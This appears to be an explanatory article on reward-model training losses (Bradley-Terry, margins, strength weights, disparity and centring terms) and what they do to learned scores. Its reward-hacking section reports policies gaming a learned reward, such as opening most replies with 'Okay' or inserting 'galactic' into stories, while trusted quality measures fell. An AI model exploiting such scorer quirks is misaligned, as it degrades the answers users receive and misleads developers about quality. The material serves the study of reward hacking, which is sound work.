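# Strength and disparity coefficients in reward modelling: what they control and whether they reduce reward hacking

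## What does a reward model learn from a preference pair, and why add coefficients?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Developers use that score as a stand-in for human judgement when they train a language model, because people could not grade every answer produced during training. The reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. A person picks the better answer in each pair, and training adjusts the network until the chosen answer tends to score higher than the rejected one.

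The usual training loss uses only which answer was chosen. Some researchers add a strength coefficient, which makes the loss depend on how much better the chosen answer is. Others add a disparity coefficient, which penalizes large differences between the two answers' scores. Either one changes the scores, and so may change the language model that learns from them. One reason to add them is to reduce reward hacking, where a language model learns to raise its score without getting better. Whether they do so is a separate question from whether they help the reward model pick the better answer in a pair.

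### From one comparison to a trained policy

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic procedure into three steps. First, developers teach a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Third, they have the language model write answers, score them with the reward model, and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's recipe for InstructGPT, the standard one when ChatGPT came out, used roughly 10,000 examples for the instruction step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

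Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. One answer is "Ten minutes, then straight into cold water." The other is "Boil it until the yolk is firm." An annotator prefers the first, which makes it the chosen answer and the second the rejected answer. When asked how strong the preference is, the annotator ticks "much better".

The reward model usually starts as a language model. Engineers add a small linear layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token into one number, the score. The model scores each answer separately. Suppose that partway through training the chosen answer gets r_c = 1.2 and the rejected answer gets r_r = 0.4. The score gap, Δ = r_c − r_r, is 0.8.

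The annotator's pair plays no part in the reinforcement learning. There the language model under training, which researchers call the policy, writes fresh answers to the egg prompt, perhaps sixteen of them, and the reward model scores each one. In GRPO, a common algorithm for this step, the training code subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and makes the answers with a positive result more likely. If the average is 1.0, an answer that scores 1.5 becomes more likely and one that scores 0.4 becomes less so. Developers often also charge the policy for drifting away from its starting model, so that it maximises

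average score − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

Here KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from its starting point to raise its score. Whatever the value of β, the reward model scores answers that no annotator has compared.

This procedure is less central than it was in 2023. In mathematics and code, a program can check the answer or run the tests, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes such verifiable rewards as the standard. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) calls rewards from rules or verifiers the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning. According to Lambert, most training setups that use such rewards leave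 out the learned reward model.

Pairwise reward models are still used where no program can check the answer. The last reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, combined verifiable rewards with preference reward models. Baldo and colleagues defend preference reward models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The main alternative in those areas is a rubric, a written list of criteria that a language model applies to each answer, and they object that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that the pairwise form is still dominant among reward models in current practice. How much of a leading model's training depends on these scores is unknown, because the companies do not publish their full recipes.

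### The Bradley-Terry loss

The usual loss comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a positive number p, its latent quality, and sets the probability that a judge prefers the chosen answer at

P = p_c / (p_c + p_r)

With qualities of 3 and 1, the judge picks the better answer 75% of the time. Writing p = exp(r) lets the score r be any number, positive or negative. Lambert then divides the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_c), which leaves

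P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_c − r_r))) = σ(Δ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Training looks for the network that makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product of all those probabilities into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximisation into a loss to minimise. For one pair the loss is

L = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + exp(−Δ))

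For the egg pair, σ(0.8) = 0.69, so the current scores imply a 69% chance that an annotator prefers the ten-minute answer, and the loss is 0.371. The loss would be 0.693 if the two scores were equal, and 1.171 if the ten-minute answer scored 0.8 lower than the other.

What the network learns depends on the slope of this curve, which is

dL/dΔ = −(1 − σ(Δ))

At a gap of 0.8, the slope of the loss is −0.31. Because Δ is the chosen score minus the rejected score, a training step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down with equal force, 0.31 each. The force shrinks as the gap grows, so a pair whose chosen score is already much higher has little further influence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

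### What the loss leaves open

Add 100 to both egg scores, making them 101.2 and 100.4. The gap is still 0.8, the probability is still 69% and the loss has not moved. Because annotators compare answers to the same prompt, the amount can even differ from prompt to prompt. For any function c(x) of the prompt x,

(r_c + c(x)) − (r_r + c(x)) = r_c − r_r

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, therefore calls the Bradley-Terry model underdetermined. A score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself, and 1.2 on the egg prompt may not indicate the same quality as 1.2 on a tax question.

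The loss also sets no upper limit on the gap for a pair whose label never varies. Its slope is negative at every finite gap Δ, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. The slope's magnitude shrinks from 0.31 at a gap of 0.8 to about 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and about 0.000045 at a gap of 10.

Disagreement among annotators would stop the growth. If a share q of them prefer the chosen answer, the average loss on the pair is

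−q · log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) · log(1 − σ(Δ))

and its slope is zero where σ(Δ) = q, that is, at Δ = log(q / (1 − q)). A 60% majority gives a best gap of 0.41, a 90% majority gives 2.20 and a 99% majority gives 4.60. With unanimity there is no finite answer. A dataset with a single label per pair looks unanimous on every pair it contains.

In practice, score gaps don't grow without limit. The network uses the same parameters for all pairs, so conflicting labels on similar answers limit the gaps. Training also stops early. Lambert says the most common practice is to make a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting. But the resulting scale isn't chosen by anyone and depends on the learning rate, the amount of data and how noisy the labels are. In *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute the uncontrolled scaling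 of reward scores during later reinforcement learning to this lack of constraint.

The standard loss does not account for how strongly an annotator prefers an answer, such as when they mark it "much better". Lambert notes that even where annotators grade answers on a scale, the most common practice is to reduce the grades to chosen and rejected. The Bradley-Terry model gives a wider score gap to a pair with a 90% majority than to one with a 60% majority, but this recovers preference strength only as far as agreement tracks strength. Annotators may agree unanimously that an answer is better because it has one fewer typo, and the loss then pushes the score gap to grow without limit even though the preference is slight. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) makes the related criticism that the standard loss fixes the link between score differences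 and preference probabilities, which leaves the learned scores too little flexibility to reflect how uncertain each preference is.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its score by exploiting errors in the reward model while the real quality of its outputs stalls or falls. To detect it, researchers need to compare the score with a gold reward, a separate and more trusted measure of quality.

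Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps to act as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model fitted to the preferences of clinical psychologists. Their gold reward was MindEval, a benchmark of mental-health support conversations. The reward model's score kept rising, but the MindEval score climbed to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by the last step. A language model grades the conversations in MindEval, so the benchmark could have faults of its own, but the score also fell, from 3.85 to 3.54, when a different model did the grading.

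Some of what the policy learned was easy to spot. The share of its replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60% during training. This opening is harmless in a single reply but becomes a problem when most replies use it. In a parallel run on short stories, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and the score on a creative-writing benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8.

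A small correlation in the training pairs would be enough to produce this. If chosen replies open with "Okay" slightly more often than rejected ones, the network can lower its loss by adding a little score for the word. This does almost no harm on the original pairs, but the policy can then use the word to raise its score on every prompt. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that hacks its reward earns higher scores on new prompts too, but the score itself is faulty.

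Baldo and colleagues tried to fix reward hacking with better data. They built about 15,000 new pairs in which the rejected reply showed at least one of the habits the policy had exploited, added them to the original set of roughly 30,000, and trained the reward model again. Its accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. The policy hacked the new reward model as well, mostly through different habits. Accuracy on pairs did not predict the hacking in either case, which is a reason to be wary of any coefficient supported only by a gain in accuracy.

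Reward hacking can also arise from quirks less visible than a favourite opening word. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) reports that many popular reward models give different scores to equally good answers, and that this oversensitivity can lead to bad policies. In its experiments, sorting scores into discrete clusters, so that near-equal answers earn the same reward, reduced reward hacking. This suggests that the policy responds to score differences that are unrelated to quality. Coefficients in the training loss are relevant because they are one way to change how large score differences become.

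### A template for the coefficients

The proposals are easier to compare inside a single formula:

L = −w · log σ(Δ − m) + λΔ² + η(r_c + r_r)²

This template combines proposals that different groups made separately, and is meant as a teaching device rather than a recipe. Setting w to 1 and everything else to 0 gives the Bradley-Terry loss. Lambert writes that most reward models have no regularisation beyond this loss.

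The table applies each coefficient separately to the egg pair, whose responses score 1.2 and 0.4. The last column shows how strongly a training step widens the gap between those scores.

| Letter | What it is for | Setting | Loss | Push on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | the plain Bradley-Terry loss | w = 1, the rest 0 | 0.371 | 0.31 |
| w, loss weight | makes the pair count for more or less | w = 2 | 0.742 | 0.62 |
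| m, margin | pushes towards a larger score gap | m = 1 | 0.798 | 0.55 |
| λ, disparity coefficient | penalises a large score gap | λ = 0.1 | 0.435 | 0.15 |
| η, centring coefficient | penalises scores whose sum is far from zero | η = 0.01 | 0.397 | 0.31 |

Each letter controls something that the plain loss leaves open. The centring term fixes the level of the scores and, in the table, doesn't change the push on the gap between them. The disparity term gives the gap a finite best value even when the label never varies. The margin m and the loss weight w can depend on preference strength, and a strength coefficient sets how much. If annotators grade strength s from 0 to 3 and "much better" counts as 2, a designer might choose m = 0.5s or w = 1 + 0.5s, which give the table's values of 1 and 2. The strength coefficient here is 0.5. So m and w can differ from pair to pair, whereas λ and η are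 usually constant for the whole dataset. A margin pushes the gap wider and a disparity penalty pushes it narrower, so a loss with both has to balance them.

The nearest formula in working software is in Swift's *RLHF*, a documentation page for an open-source training toolkit:

−log σ(r_c − r_r − m) + λ(r_c + r_r)²

The λ in that formula is the centring coefficient, which the template calls η. The toolkit's version of this loss has no loss weight or gap penalty, and both m and its λ default to 0. Hugging Face recommends 0.01 for the same centring coefficient and credits the term to a 2024 paper on reward-model ensembles, *Helping or Herding?*.

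"Strength coefficient" and "disparity coefficient" are descriptive names, and no published loss appears to define the two together. A search for them will find little because the literature discusses the same ideas under margins, loss scaling, regularisation and centring. *Adaptive Preference Scaling*, for example, has an instance-specific scaling factor, and *ResponseRank* (2025) uses "preference strength" in the sense adopted here but calls the per-pair numbers "loss scaling factors". These labels can mislead. Lambert discusses the margin in Meta's Llama 2 under regularisation, although a margin encourages larger gaps and a regulariser would normally restrain them. The letter λ can mislead too, since in Baldo and colleagues it multiplies penalties on the policy's answers during reinforcement learning and is not part of the reward model's loss.

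## What does a margin change in the learned scores?

A margin is an amount m that the loss function subtracts from the score gap:

L = −log σ(Δ − m) = log(1 + exp(m − Δ))

Meta introduced this loss in 2023 for Llama 2. It set m from the annotator's rating, so a pair with a clear winner got a large margin and a near-tie got none. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) writes the subtracted amount as α·m, where m is the rating as a number and α, the strength coefficient, scales it. The survey attributes the same kind of margin to another reward model, UltraRM.

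A loss described as having a margin does not always subtract one. The "Bradley-Terry loss with margin" in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) multiplies each pair's loss by 1, 3 or 10 and subtracts nothing, so its "margin" is a loss weight.

### The push on a single pair

Differentiating the loss with respect to the gap gives

dL/dΔ = −(1 − σ(Δ − m)) = −σ(m − Δ)

so the push that widens the gap has size σ(m − Δ). Take the egg pair a little later in training, when its gap has reached 1. With no margin the push is σ(−1) = 0.27. With m = 3 it is σ(2) = 0.88. The scores are in the right order either way, but with the margin this pair pulls on the network more than three times as hard.

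| Score gap Δ | Push, m = 0 | Push, m = 1 | Push, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Each column is the same curve, shifted by m. A pair with a margin of 3 and a gap of 3 gets a push of 0.50, the same as the plain loss gives to two equal scores. Most of the push that a margin adds goes to pairs that the model already orders correctly, or nearly so. A margin can add little to a pair that the model gets badly wrong, because the push can never exceed 1. At a gap of −3, a margin of 3 raises the push only from 0.95 to just under 1.

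*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which presents a set of human-rated answer pairs and compares several losses on it, warns that a margin can produce a high loss on a correct prediction, which could lead the model away from that prediction. It calculates a loss of 2.13 for a pair with a gap of 1 and a margin of 3. A pair that the model has in the wrong order, with a gap of −1 and a margin of 1, has the same loss and the same push of 0.88.

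The warning can't literally be true of the pair itself, because the pair's own gradient only ever widens its score gap. Any harm must come through the parameters that all pairs share. A training step that widens a correctly ranked pair's gap from 1 towards 3 may change other pairs' scores in the wrong direction, and it competes with the steps that would correct them.

### A wider gap, but no limit on it

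With the loss above, a pair can finish training with a gap below m, though its loss will be higher than if the gap were larger. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists margin loss among the remedies for the weaknesses of the Bradley-Terry loss, but its explanation that margin loss requires a minimum gap is too strong for this version. The loss has no threshold at Δ = m, where it is 0.693 and the push is 0.50. Beyond m the push keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the margin loss, like the plain loss, sets no upper limit on the gap when the label never varies.

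A simplified case shows how much wider the gap gets. Suppose one pair's gap could move freely, with no other pairs in the way, and let t be the number of training steps times the step size. The gap grows at the rate σ(m − Δ). Starting from equal scores, the solution is

Δ + exp(Δ − m) = t + exp(−m)

At t = 20 the gap is 2.90 without a margin and 5.67 with m = 3. At t = 200 the gaps are 5.28 and 8.26, so the margin has added 2.98, almost exactly its own size. Both gaps keep growing, roughly with the logarithm of t. In a real network the other pairs interfere, so the margin is unlikely to add the full 3 points.

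Some losses stop widening the score gap Δ once it reaches the margin m. *Skywork-Reward* (2024), the report on a family of open reward models, tried two of them. The hinge loss, max(0, m − Δ), has a constant gradient until the gap reaches m and no gradient after that. The margin mean-squared-error loss, (Δ − m)², widens the gap when it is below m and narrows it when it is above. With m = 3 and a gap of 5, the hinge loss has no gradient, the squared loss narrows the gap with a gradient of magnitude 4, and the log-sigmoid margin loss still widens it with a gradient of magnitude 0.12.

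The missing limit also weakens the margin, because m is a fixed number of points while the scale of the scores can grow. A margin of 3 has a large effect when typical gaps are around 2, but almost none when they are around 15. As an example of a large scale, the best reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which used a loss weight rather than a margin, gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on a standard set of test answers.

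Scores can still grow without limit when the boundaries between ratings are learned instead of fixed by hand. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that if every training pair falls within the right boundaries, multiplying all scores and boundaries by any number above 1 lowers their loss further. They had to add a penalty on the boundaries to get a finite solution.

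### When annotators disagree

Disagreement does stop the growth, as it does for the plain loss, but a margin moves the stopping point. Let a share p of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and let the same margin apply to every label, whichever answer it favours. Write Δ for A's score minus B's. When an annotator picks A, the loss is −log σ(Δ − m). When an annotator picks B, B becomes the chosen answer, the gap becomes −Δ, and the loss is −log σ(−Δ − m). The average loss is

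−p · log σ(Δ − m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−Δ − m)

and it is lowest where the pushes from the two camps cancel:

p · σ(m − Δ) = (1 − p) · σ(m + Δ)

With m = 0 this gives back the plain loss's best gap, log(p / (1 − p)), which is the log-odds that an annotator prefers A. With a margin, writing u for exp(Δ) turns the condition into a quadratic,

(1 − p) · exp(−m) · u² − (2p − 1) · u − p · exp(−m) = 0

and the logarithm of its positive root is the best gap.

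| Share preferring A | Best gap, m = 0 | Best gap, m = 1 | Best gap, m = 3 | σ(Δ) at m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.37 | 1.55 | 83% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.32 | 91% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 1.78 | 3.70 | 98% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 5.08 | 99.4% |

In the 75% row, three labels push the gap wider for every one that pushes it narrower, so the pushes balance only when each majority label pushes a third as hard as each minority label. Under the plain loss, that happens at a gap of 1.10. With m = 3, each majority label still pushes at half its maximum strength when the gap reaches 3, so the pushes balance at a wider gap of 3.70.

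The gap is therefore no longer the log-odds of the preference. Applying the logistic function to 3.70 implies that 98% of annotators prefer A, when 75% do. The distortion is worst near an even split. With a 55% majority, the margin makes the gap almost eight times as wide.

If every pair had the same known margin, one could undo this using the balance condition, p / (1 − p) = σ(m + Δ) / σ(m − Δ). But margins based on the annotator's rating differ from pair to pair, and an answer that the policy has just written has no rating, so there is no m to use in the correction.

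Afsharrad and colleagues argue that hand-set margins are ad hoc because they do not correspond to any model of how people give ratings. The arithmetic supports this criticism. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that A wins and the probability that B wins add up to 1. With a margin of m = 3 and A scoring 1 higher than B, the corresponding terms are σ(1 − 3) = 0.12 and σ(−1 − 3) = 0.02, which leaves 86% unaccounted for. Treating the remainder as the probability of a tie would be odd, because the loss gives its largest margins to the pairs furthest from a tie.

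Margins that vary with the rating also widen the gap a lot when the majority has a strong preference, but barely narrow it when the minority does. Suppose three annotators find A slightly better and a fourth finds B slightly better, all with m = 1. The best gap is 1.78. If the fourth annotator instead finds B significantly better, with m = 3, the best gap falls only to 1.71, because the dissenter's push was already at 0.94 and can't go above 1. If the three find A significantly better and the fourth still finds B only slightly better, the best gap rises to 3.71.

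### What Meta found with Llama 2

Meta's annotators picked the better of two answers and rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (a category that included "unsure"). Meta then trained its helpfulness reward model with no margin, small margins, and margins three times as large, and measured how often each version scored the chosen answer higher on held-out pairs. In the survey's notation, if the ratings count as 3, 2, 1 and 0, the small margins have α = 1/3 and the large ones have α = 1.

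| Margins, from clearest pairs to near-ties | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small: 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large: 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The large margins raised accuracy on the clearest pairs by 1.6 points over no margin. On the near-ties, accuracy was 0.2 points lower than with no margin and 0.7 points lower than with the small margins. Near-ties have a margin of zero in every row, so their loss function was always the same. The drop must have come from the other pairs, whose larger gradients updated the same parameters.

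Meta was willing to accept that trade-off because it argued that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the chat model. It also noted that annotators agree more on those pairs. On near-ties, every version's accuracy is within a few points of chance, so there may be little signal to lose.

The average gain was half a point, and even that is uncertain. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each of its 14 weekly batches for testing. If the test set had about 14,000 pairs, the standard error on each average would be about 0.4 points. The differences between versions are somewhat more certain than this suggests, because Meta tested them on the same pairs, but it reported a single figure for each setting, with no repeated training runs.

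The margins changed the scores more visibly than they changed the accuracy. When Meta plotted the scores of its test answers, the versions with margins gave more extreme scores, which formed two peaks, and larger margins made the split more pronounced. Meta did not explain the mechanism in detail, but how strongly the loss pushes scores apart suggests one. Because the reward model scores each answer separately, it can reach a gap of 3 or more on pairs with a clear winner only by giving high scores to answers that look like typical winners and low scores to those that look like typical losers. Training also keeps widening gaps of 1 or 2, which the plain loss would leave nearly unchanged, so fewer scores stay in the middle.

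Meta warned that reinforcement learning algorithms such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which it used to train Llama 2's chat version, can be sensitive to changes in the score distribution. It called for more work on calibrating reward models. The ablation measured only the reward model's accuracy and scores, so it can't show whether the two peaks made the resulting chat model better or worse.

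A separate check is somewhat reassuring. Meta had three people rate each of a set of answers on a seven-point scale, and the average score from its reward models rose with the human rating. The scores could still form two peaks with few answers in between, because the average will rise smoothly if better answers are more likely to land in the upper peak.

Afsharrad and colleagues later tested more directly whether a margin makes score gaps reflect preference strength. They trained a reward model with margins, froze it, and then fitted the boundaries that best converted its score gaps into annotators' seven possible ratings. On 448 held-out pairs, the predicted rating was exactly right 16.1% of the time, barely above the 14.3% expected from uniform guessing, and within one level 48.7% of the time. The task is hard, since even a model that learned its boundaries during training was exactly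 right on only 29.7% of pairs. But if the margins had spread the pairs out by strength as intended, the fitted boundaries should have predicted the ratings more accurately.

### Why Llama 3 dropped the margin

Meta kept Llama 2's reward-model objective for Llama 3 but removed the margin because the improvements had diminished as the data grew, according to its 2024 report on Llama 3. The report gives no figures with that explanation.

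More data could plausibly make a margin redundant, because with enough comparisons the choices may already supply most of what the strength ratings would add. A larger dataset contains more answers of intermediate quality. If A beats B and B beats C, the score gap between A and C is the sum of those two gaps, so the plain loss can learn that A is far better than C without a strength rating. Annotators also agree more on clear pairs, and the plain loss already turns agreement into wider gaps.

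If that account is right, a margin should help most when data is scarce, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* offers a rough test. It trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on only about 6,600 tasks, whereas Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2. It compared a plain loss with a loss that used margins of 1, 2 and 3 on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Both losses scored 91.5 overall, but with the margin, accuracy rose from 90.5 to 94.6 on safety questions and fell from 97.9 to 94.8 on reasoning.

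When the researchers started instead from a model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, training with the margin loss gave a score of 93.0 and training with the plain loss gave 92.7. The starting model had already scored 93.0, so the margin loss did not improve its accuracy. The 0.3 difference between the two losses is within the benchmark's sampling error.

The results in *Skywork-Reward* are consistent with this, though its losses used one constant margin that did not reflect preference strength. On a 27-billion-parameter model, the plain loss scored 93.8 on RewardBench, the hinge loss 93.3 and the squared loss 92.3. Afsharrad and colleagues used a strength-based margin as a baseline on three base models, two datasets and two benchmarks. Its performance was inconsistent. Among the three hand-set methods they compared, it came first in four of the twelve comparisons and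 last in three. They did not include a plain Bradley-Terry model in those comparisons, so the results do not show whether the margin is better than no margin.

On this evidence, the simpler explanation is that the gain was always small. It was half a point in Meta's own test, and there was no clear gain on a much smaller dataset, so there was little for scale to reduce. The comparison is confounded because the later experiments also started from stronger language models, which may need less help from the ratings.

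Two other changes at Meta may also have mattered. For Llama 3, it trained the reward model only on pairs whose chosen answer annotators had rated "significantly better" or "better". Those pairs would have had margins of 3 and 2 on Llama 2's larger scale, or 1 and 2/3 on its smaller one. The filtering therefore removed nearly all the contrast between clear pairs and near-ties, which was the information the margin carried.

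Meta also used the Llama 3 reward model differently. It typically sampled 10 to 30 answers to each prompt and trained on the one with the highest score. It had explored PPO but preferred a method that learns directly from preference pairs. Picking the top answer depends only on the order of the scores, so widening the gaps between them did not help by itself. A margin could help only by improving the order, and it had a weak record of doing so.

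No report on a named model from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe a reward model with a fixed, strength-based margin, although the leading companies don't publish enough to rule out that they use one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trained its conventional reward models with a loss weight instead, citing the earlier comparison on HelpSteer2 data. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025), on a reward model for images and text, used the plain loss and left out pairs of equal or nearly equal quality, much as Meta had done for Llama 3.

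Research has moved towards estimating margins from data. Examples are *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), which reports a slight improvement from an adaptive margin, and *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025). The fixed margin now appears mainly in textbooks, as an option in training toolkits, and as a baseline for newer methods.

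## What does weighting a pair's loss by preference strength change?

A loss weight multiplies a pair's whole loss, whereas a margin shifts the score gap inside it:

L = −w · log σ(Δ)

If a rating of "much better" gives the egg pair a weight of w = 3, the pair adds as much to the total loss as three copies of it would with w = 1. The push on the gap is w · σ(−Δ), so a weight of 3 triples the push at every gap. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which introduced this loss for strength ratings, also compares it to sampling the stronger preferences repeatedly.

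The effect of weighting depends mostly on the ratios between weights. Multiplying every weight in the dataset by 10 acts like raising the learning rate, and optimisers such as AdamW cancel most of that effect because they divide each step by the size of recent gradients.

### The best gap stays at the log-odds

Suppose a share p of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and every label on the pair carries the same weight. With Δ as A's score minus B's, the average loss is

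−w · [p · log σ(Δ) + (1 − p) · log σ(−Δ)]

The weight w multiplies a pair's whole loss, so it doesn't change which reward gap minimizes that loss. The best gap is log(p / (1 − p)), the same as under the plain loss. For a 75% majority (p = 0.75), the best gap is 1.10 whether w is 1, 3 or 10. A margin of 3 would raise it to 3.70.

A unanimous pair has no finite best gap, and there the weight changes how fast the gap grows. If one pair's gap could move freely from zero, with t again standing for training steps times step size, it would follow

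Δ + exp(Δ) = w · t + 1

At t = 200, the gap is 5.28 with w = 1 and 6.39 with w = 3, a difference of almost exactly log 3. This is because the weighted push at wide gaps is close to w · exp(−Δ) = exp(log w − Δ), the push under a margin of log w. In the long run, a weight of 3 therefore widens a unanimous pair's gap about as much as a margin of 1.1, and a weight of 10 about as much as a margin of 2.3.

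### When the weight depends on the label

Annotators who prefer A may feel less strongly than those who prefer B. Let the first group's labels carry weight w_A and the second group's w_B. The two pushes cancel where

p · w_A · σ(−Δ) = (1 − p) · w_B · σ(Δ)

and the best gap becomes

Δ = log(p · w_A / ((1 − p) · w_B))

If 60% of labels call A slightly better, with weight 1, and 40% call B much better, with weight 3, the plain loss scores A higher by log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. The weighted loss gives log(0.6 / 1.2) = −0.69, so B scores higher. Margins of 1 and 3 would leave A ahead by 0.40, because a margin can't raise the size of a dissenting label's gradient with respect to the score difference above 1. With weights of 1 and 3, a minority with a strong preference overturns any majority below 75% with a slight one, whereas the same numbers used as margins overturn only majorities below about 57%.

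Whether a developer should want this depends on what the ratings measure. If they measure how much is at stake, it is reasonable to add them up and let 40% × 3 outweigh 60% × 1. The annotation guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference* fit that reading fairly well. Annotators are told to choose "slightly better" only for minor differences and matters of taste, and "much better" when one answer is correct and the other isn't. So the 40% may have spotted an error that the 60% missed while comparing the formatting.

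The case for weighting is much weaker when annotators rate by feel. An annotator who habitually picks the extreme option counts three times as much as a cautious colleague. The 3 also comes from how the options are numbered, not from a measurement. In the example, any ratio above 1.5 reverses the ranking, so weights of 1 and 1.4 would favour A while weights of 1 and 3 favour B. Afsharrad and colleagues object to these weights on the same grounds as they object to hand-set margins. With weighting, the reward gap also no longer estimates the share of people who prefer A. In the example, σ(−0.69) gives 33%, but the true share is 60%.

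Most datasets keep one label per pair, so this reversal can't happen within a single pair, but it can still happen across pairs that the network can't distinguish. If the shorter answer is slightly better in 60% of such pairs and the longer one is much better in the other 40%, the weighted loss trains the network to score longer answers higher in general. A policy could exploit that by padding everything it writes.

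### How HelpSteer2-Preference tested it

Nvidia's researchers had three to five annotators compare each pair of answers. Annotators could rate either answer "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, or mark that neither was valid. The researchers left out a tie option to discourage annotators from staying neutral.

For each pair, they kept the three closest ratings and rounded their average. They then dropped the 10% of tasks where those three ratings still spanned more than two points, and the 22% whose average rounded to zero. That left 6,766 pairs for training and 352 for validation. Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.489 on the raw ratings to 0.878 on the final set.

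Much of that rise comes from the procedure, since keeping only the three most similar ratings raises agreement whatever the annotators think. The raw 0.489 is a better guide to how reliable one person's strength rating is. The procedure also resolves the 60/40 case before training. If three of five annotators call A slightly better and two call B much better, it keeps the three matching ratings and records the pair as "A slightly better".

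The researchers compared the plain, margin and weighted losses on eight invented cases, and the table gives the rounded results. The last two columns give the slope of the loss in each case, because training updates depend on the slope rather than the value of the loss.

| Score gap | Rating | Plain loss | Margin loss | Weighted loss | Push, margin | Push, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
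| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| −3 | 1 | 3.05 | 4.02 | 3.05 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

The researchers point out that the weighted loss stays below 1 on every correctly ordered pair and is about 50% higher than the margin loss on the worst mistake. In the case they criticise most, a gap of 1 on a "much better" pair, the margin loss is more than twice the weighted loss, yet the two pushes are nearly equal. The pushes differ much more at the extremes, where the weighted push is almost three times as strong on the worst mistake but less than a third as strong on a "much better" pair that already has a gap of 3. Weighting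 therefore adds extra push mainly on mistakes.

They also expect weights to make training more robust to labelling errors, because annotators make more mistakes on close pairs, which carry the least weight. That seems plausible, but an error on a "much better" pair counts triple. If the model correctly scores the better response 3 points higher but the label is reversed, the push in the wrong direction is 2.86.

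On the RewardBench benchmark, the weighted loss came out ahead from both starting points:

| Starting model | Plain | Margin | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, "from scratch" | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Regression model, already trained to predict helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

Only the weighted loss improved on the regression model's own score of 93.0. Most of its consistent gain over the plain loss came from the Chat-Hard category, which pairs a good answer with a great one. Weighting raised accuracy in that category by 3.2 points when training started from scratch and by 2.8 when it started from the regression model. Accuracy on reasoning fell by 1.9 points when training from scratch and rose by 1.3 when starting from the regression model.

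The scores for all three losses are inflated by how they were selected. For each loss, the researchers tried three learning rates, tested the last checkpoint and the three with the lowest validation loss, and reported the best RewardBench score, which may be the highest of up to 12. Sampling error is roughly half a point for a single score, and they reported no repeated runs. A gain of about 1 point from both starting points is probably real, but a small part of it could be due to lucky selection.

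Cleaning the labels mattered about as much as choosing the loss. Putting back the tasks with widely spread ratings lowered the score from 93.7 to 92.7, and also averaging all the annotators' ratings, instead of the closest three, lowered it to 92.3.

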